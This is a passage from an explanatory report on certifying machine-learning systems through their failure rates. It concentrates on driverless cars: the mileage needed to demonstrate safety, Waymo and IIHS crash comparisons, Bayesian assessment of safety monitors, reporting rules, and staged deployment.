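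Khlaaf would start from broader methods such as MIL-STD-882E, which still use some probabilities. For example, Khlaaf considers a language model whose answers encode bias against some groups, and rates the likelihood of harm as "occasional", between 10^-3 and 10^-1. Somebody has to choose that band, and although such a wide band looks less precise than a failure rate, the evidence for it may be no better.

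False precision is a danger because a developer who must meet a limit has an incentive to find a calculation that meets it. Levy and Perl allow testers to narrow the range of disturbances if the scores don't fit a normal curve, as long as they flag what they left out. A developer could use this to certify a network for the conditions in which it does well. Ladkin's account of how Boeing classified MCAS suggests that the same can happen with conventional software.

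A limit on the failure rate makes sense where testers can check it. For a network that supports a function with a tolerable failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, a regulator could reasonably require 300,000 hours of representative, failure-free operation in addition to the learning assurance objectives. At 10^-9 per hour, a limit can still guide the design of the whole system, including its backups, but nobody has enough evidence to certify that the network itself meets it. For a general-purpose model, a regulator would have to pick a use and define what counts as a dangerous answer before choosing a limit.

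## Can deployment supply the failure rates that certification lacks?

A regulator who can't verify a failure rate before approval could try to measure it afterwards. Driverless cars are the best test of this approach. They rely on learned components to recognise people and vehicles, and in the United States their operators must report crashes. One operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate per mile.

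### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They took the human rate from 2013, when American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, and the miles are independent, its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. Setting this to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, with F at the human rate gives

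n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the 3/t formula with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years without a death to meet the requirement. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the fatality rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

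To show an improvement, the upper limit on the fleet's estimated death rate has to fall below the human rate. If the cars really kill 20 per cent fewer people, this method needs about five billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of showing it, and about 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. Large improvements are much easier to show. Cars that kill 80 per cent fewer people have a 55 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, which would show that they are safer than human drivers.

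The death rate for human drivers is also an easier target than aviation's. At 25 miles an hour, it is about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, or 270 times aviation's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could show by test driving before release that its cars met even this target. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

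That project became Waymo, which has accumulated miles much faster since it began carrying paying passengers. Its driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and over 220 million three months later, according to a company post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, about 16 million miles a month, the fleet would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. Whether it has met Kalra and Paddock's test also depends on the number of deaths, and Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

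### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's own researchers have produced many of the comparisons with human drivers. One of these, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. They found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of new cars with modern safety features. Waymo claims 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 220 million miles to March 2026.

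The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

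| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
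| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | Not given |

The overall reduction is too large to be due to chance. The evidence for pedestrians and cyclists is much weaker, because both intervals include 1, which means no difference from human drivers. Waymo's own paper found large reductions for both groups, but it counted injuries rather than police-reportable crashes and raised the human rate by adding an estimate of the crashes that human drivers never report. The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes.

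The comparison depends heavily on a judgement about which incidents to count. Until 2025, operators had to report any physical contact, while human drivers often don't report even serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 64 of 372 incidents. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate.

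Their judgement seems sensible, though. Records mention police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes they marked "yes", 42 per cent of the "maybes" and 16 per cent of the rest. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their 372 crashes, and the rate based on those 83 would still be 59 per cent below the human rate.

Waymo's injury figures also look better because the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so nobody inside could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint covering all US operators, found that 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it is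 not evidence of how well the software drives.

Critics also object to the standard of comparison. Streetsblog (2026), a news site that covers walking, cycling and public transport, reported the IIHS results under a headline calling human drivers far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers doesn't make a car safe. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

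### What the record says about deaths

Waymo's driverless cars were in no fatal crashes during the IIHS study. Human drivers in the same cities were in 4,895, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each driver. At the human rate, a fleet driving Waymo's 50 million miles would average about 1.1 fatal crashes and have a one in three chance of having none. The 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate is six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

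Researchers can try to estimate fatal crashes from less serious ones. Human drivers in the study had 184 reported crashes for each fatal one. If the same ratio applied to Waymo, its 64 crashes would correspond to about 0.35 fatal crashes, well below the 1.1 expected of human drivers. But software may crash in different ways from people, so a car that rarely has minor crashes could still occasionally drive into a crossing at full speed.

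Not every crash is a software failure, since a car waiting at a red light may be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main cause of ten of the 64 crashes. That is one per five million miles, or about 5 × 10^-6 per hour at 25 miles an hour. This is a rough failure rate, measured on public roads, for a system that relies on machine learning. No test before release could have supplied it. It is probably too low, because it leaves out errors that other drivers corrected by braking or swerving.

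The estimate also relies on accounts written by the operator. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from these accounts and compared its answers with the separately recorded points of contact. The contact data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. People reading the same accounts may also be misled, though less often.

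No such estimate exists for most other operators, because they don't publish mileage, and one company's good record is poor evidence about another's cars. In San Francisco, where state regulators collected some mileage data, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, based on less than two million miles combined. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

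### When the log omits the kind of failure

Suppose a car has a safety monitor that checks each planned movement and either allows it or brakes. The monitor can brake when it shouldn't (a false alarm) or fail to brake when it should (a miss). Salako and Muhammad, of City St George's, University of London, studied what happens when the car's log records that the monitor failed but not whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss.

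The analysis used conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from worst-case beliefs. In its example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure before release that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it meets a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference.

Now suppose it fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor's confidence drops, and the question is how many more correct decisions will restore it:

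- If the log says only that a failure occurred, about ten billion are enough.
- If the log gives the type, and the assessor has evidence that neither type can be rarer than some tiny minimum, the answer is about ten trillion.
- If the log gives the type but the assessor has no such evidence, no number is enough.

The last answer seems strange because more information has made the assessor's position worse. A sceptic could have believed beforehand that a good monitor of this kind sometimes gives false alarms but never misses. Under that belief, a single miss proves that this monitor isn't a good one, however many successes follow. When the log doesn't record whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm, the calculation leaves out this belief. The assessor thinks the result is the worst case, but it is the worst case only for a less detailed description of what happened. Salako and Muhammad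 propose repeating the calculation for every possible mix of misses and false alarms and using the lowest confidence that results.

They also examined an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulate, this assessor gains confidence at first but eventually loses it, because a very long run without failure starts to look more like a long spell of easy conditions than like good software.

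The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real fleet. The method covers only one version of the software in one set of driving conditions. But it shows that a regulator should decide, before the cars go on the road, what their logs must contain, since nobody can later recover details that weren't recorded.

### Is safer on average safe enough?

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that regulators shouldn't rely on total harm alone, even if they could measure it. They agree that driverless cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but regard this as only one of several conditions the cars should meet.

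The first difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare driverless cars with. A new robotaxi on dry city streets has advantages over the average American car, which is about 12 years old and is also driven on dangerous rural roads in snow. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate by a factor of five. Some of the safety benefit may also come from equipment other than the driving software. If a driverless car has automatic emergency braking and most human-driven cars don't, the braking could hide that the software makes the car more dangerous than a human driver would.

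A lower total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses, which few people would accept. The IIHS data don't rule out a milder version of this problem, since Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could be anywhere from a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

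They also want the software held to the rules that apply to human drivers. A court doesn't let a long record of careful driving excuse somebody who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and they see no reason to let the lives a fleet has saved elsewhere excuse its manufacturer. They also want companies to count crashes for which somebody else was legally to blame, because a robotaxi that brakes without warning may be hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being at fault.

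Others put more weight on the total. Koopman and Widen cite an argument by Kalra and Groves that regulators should allow driverless cars as soon as they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, because waiting would lead to more deaths. That argument is strong if the 10 per cent is known. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10 per cent reduction in deaths would take more than 20 billion miles of driving, so in practice the decision would rest on a forecast. Koopman and Widen think manufacturers should support such forecasts by following the industry's own safety standards, which US law doesn't require them to do.

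### A fleet that keeps changing

The mileage calculation assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini making this point while defending the RAND result. But driverless cars receive regular software updates. Assuming monthly updates, each version of Waymo's software would cover about 16 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage could show only that the rate is below 18 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 17 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

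The 68 per cent reduction is therefore an average over many versions of the software. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which suggests that updates have helped, but these rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, so the fall could be due to chance. The record is better evidence about how well the company develops and checks its software than about the version now on the road. That is still useful, but a good average can conceal one bad product, as the aviation record did before the 737 MAX.

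The same update also reaches every car. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdrew it, and that a power cut affecting traffic signals could confuse hundreds of cars at once. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake on the same day. A forecast that assumes crashes are independent would not account for this danger.

### What companies have to report

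The American crash data exist because of a Standing General Order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued in 2021, mainly to help find defects and order recalls. The version in force since June 2025 no longer covers every slight contact, and its damage thresholds are closer to those for police reports. That should make comparisons with human drivers easier, but a series that crosses June 2025 will show a fall in reported crashes caused by the rule change rather than by any gain in safety.

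| Reporting rule | What companies report | Does it require hours or miles? | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on automated driving | Crashes in which the automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds, above set thresholds | No | Yes, with parts of the accounts removed |
| US medical device reporting | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause them if repeated | No | Yes, in an FDA database |
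| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, for high-risk systems | No | The Act provides for no public register |

None of the three requires the denominator of a failure rate, such as miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that without mileage nobody can say how often other companies' cars crash, and the institute's president said the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Researchers who improvise a denominator can easily get the rate wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California, and warns that the two don't match.

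The crash counts in the numerator also have problems. Jang found that Waymo records its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator. A researcher who selects only cars with no operator therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one crash from another company.

Towing is also an unreliable measure of crash severity. In 791 of 2,450 crashes, only the automated car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. This is probably mainly because companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

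Jang's approach does not need mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Regulators can use this comparison to decide which types of crash to examine, but the mix would be the same if a company's cars crashed ten times as often in every category.

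Teoh and colleagues suggest inexpensive changes to NHTSA's crash data. NHTSA could keep one record per crash, use the injury and crash codes already in police databases, and require mileage reports by month, place and type of operation. Adding the software version would let researchers separate each version's record from the others.

Failure rates are harder to measure for medical devices and high-risk AI systems than for vehicles, because an hour of use is harder to define than a mile driven. For a network that marks fractures on X-rays, someone would have to count the images it read and notice the fractures it missed. Europe also has little to count so far, because its obligations for high-risk AI systems have not yet taken effect.

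### Releasing in stages

If a failure rate can only be measured in use, a regulator can limit how much the software is used while the evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed basing each expansion of a fleet on a cautious estimate of the chance that its next period of operation will be free of failures, much as Rushby and colleagues suggested for new airliners. The table gives the expected number of fatal crashes in three stages, taking the rate for human drivers as 2.2 per 100 million miles.

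| Stage | If as safe as human drivers | If 10 times as dangerous | If 100 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 million miles | 0.2 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 100 million miles | 2.2 | 22 | 220 |

Software 100 times as dangerous as a human driver has an 89 per cent chance of a fatal crash in the first stage. If the regulator stops the release there, perhaps one or two people die instead of 220. Software ten times as dangerous has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the first stage but only an 11 per cent chance of getting through the second. Staged release works much less well against software that is only twice as dangerous, which has a 62 per cent chance of completing both stages without a fatal crash. In the third stage it would have about four fatal crashes, compared with two for software as safe as a human driver, and chance could easily explain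 that difference.

Ordinary crashes give an earlier warning. Human drivers have about four reported crashes per million miles, so ten million miles are enough to detect software that crashes twice as often. A sensible scheme would use ordinary crashes to decide on early expansions of deployment, investigate each serious crash, and return the software to a smaller deployment after a major update. California already distinguishes between supervised testing, driverless pilots and full deployment. According to Koopman and Widen, the federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly through recalls after a dangerous feature is on the road.

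Staged release reduces the total harm from bad software, but the remaining harm falls on people near the first deployments. Passengers choose to ride and the company earns money from the trip, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in the first cities are exposed without choosing to be. Most of the benefit goes to people who travel later, when the software is better. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from present to future road users and call it ethically controversial. They also ask whether companies should test prototypes in historically disadvantaged areas, where injured residents are likely to receive less compensation than people elsewhere.

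Test drivers can bear legal risk too. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its human supervisor was reportedly looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the driver was inattentive and that Uber's safety culture had serious weaknesses. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charges. Koopman and Widen propose holding the manufacturer responsible when software drives negligently, but US law on this is unsettled.
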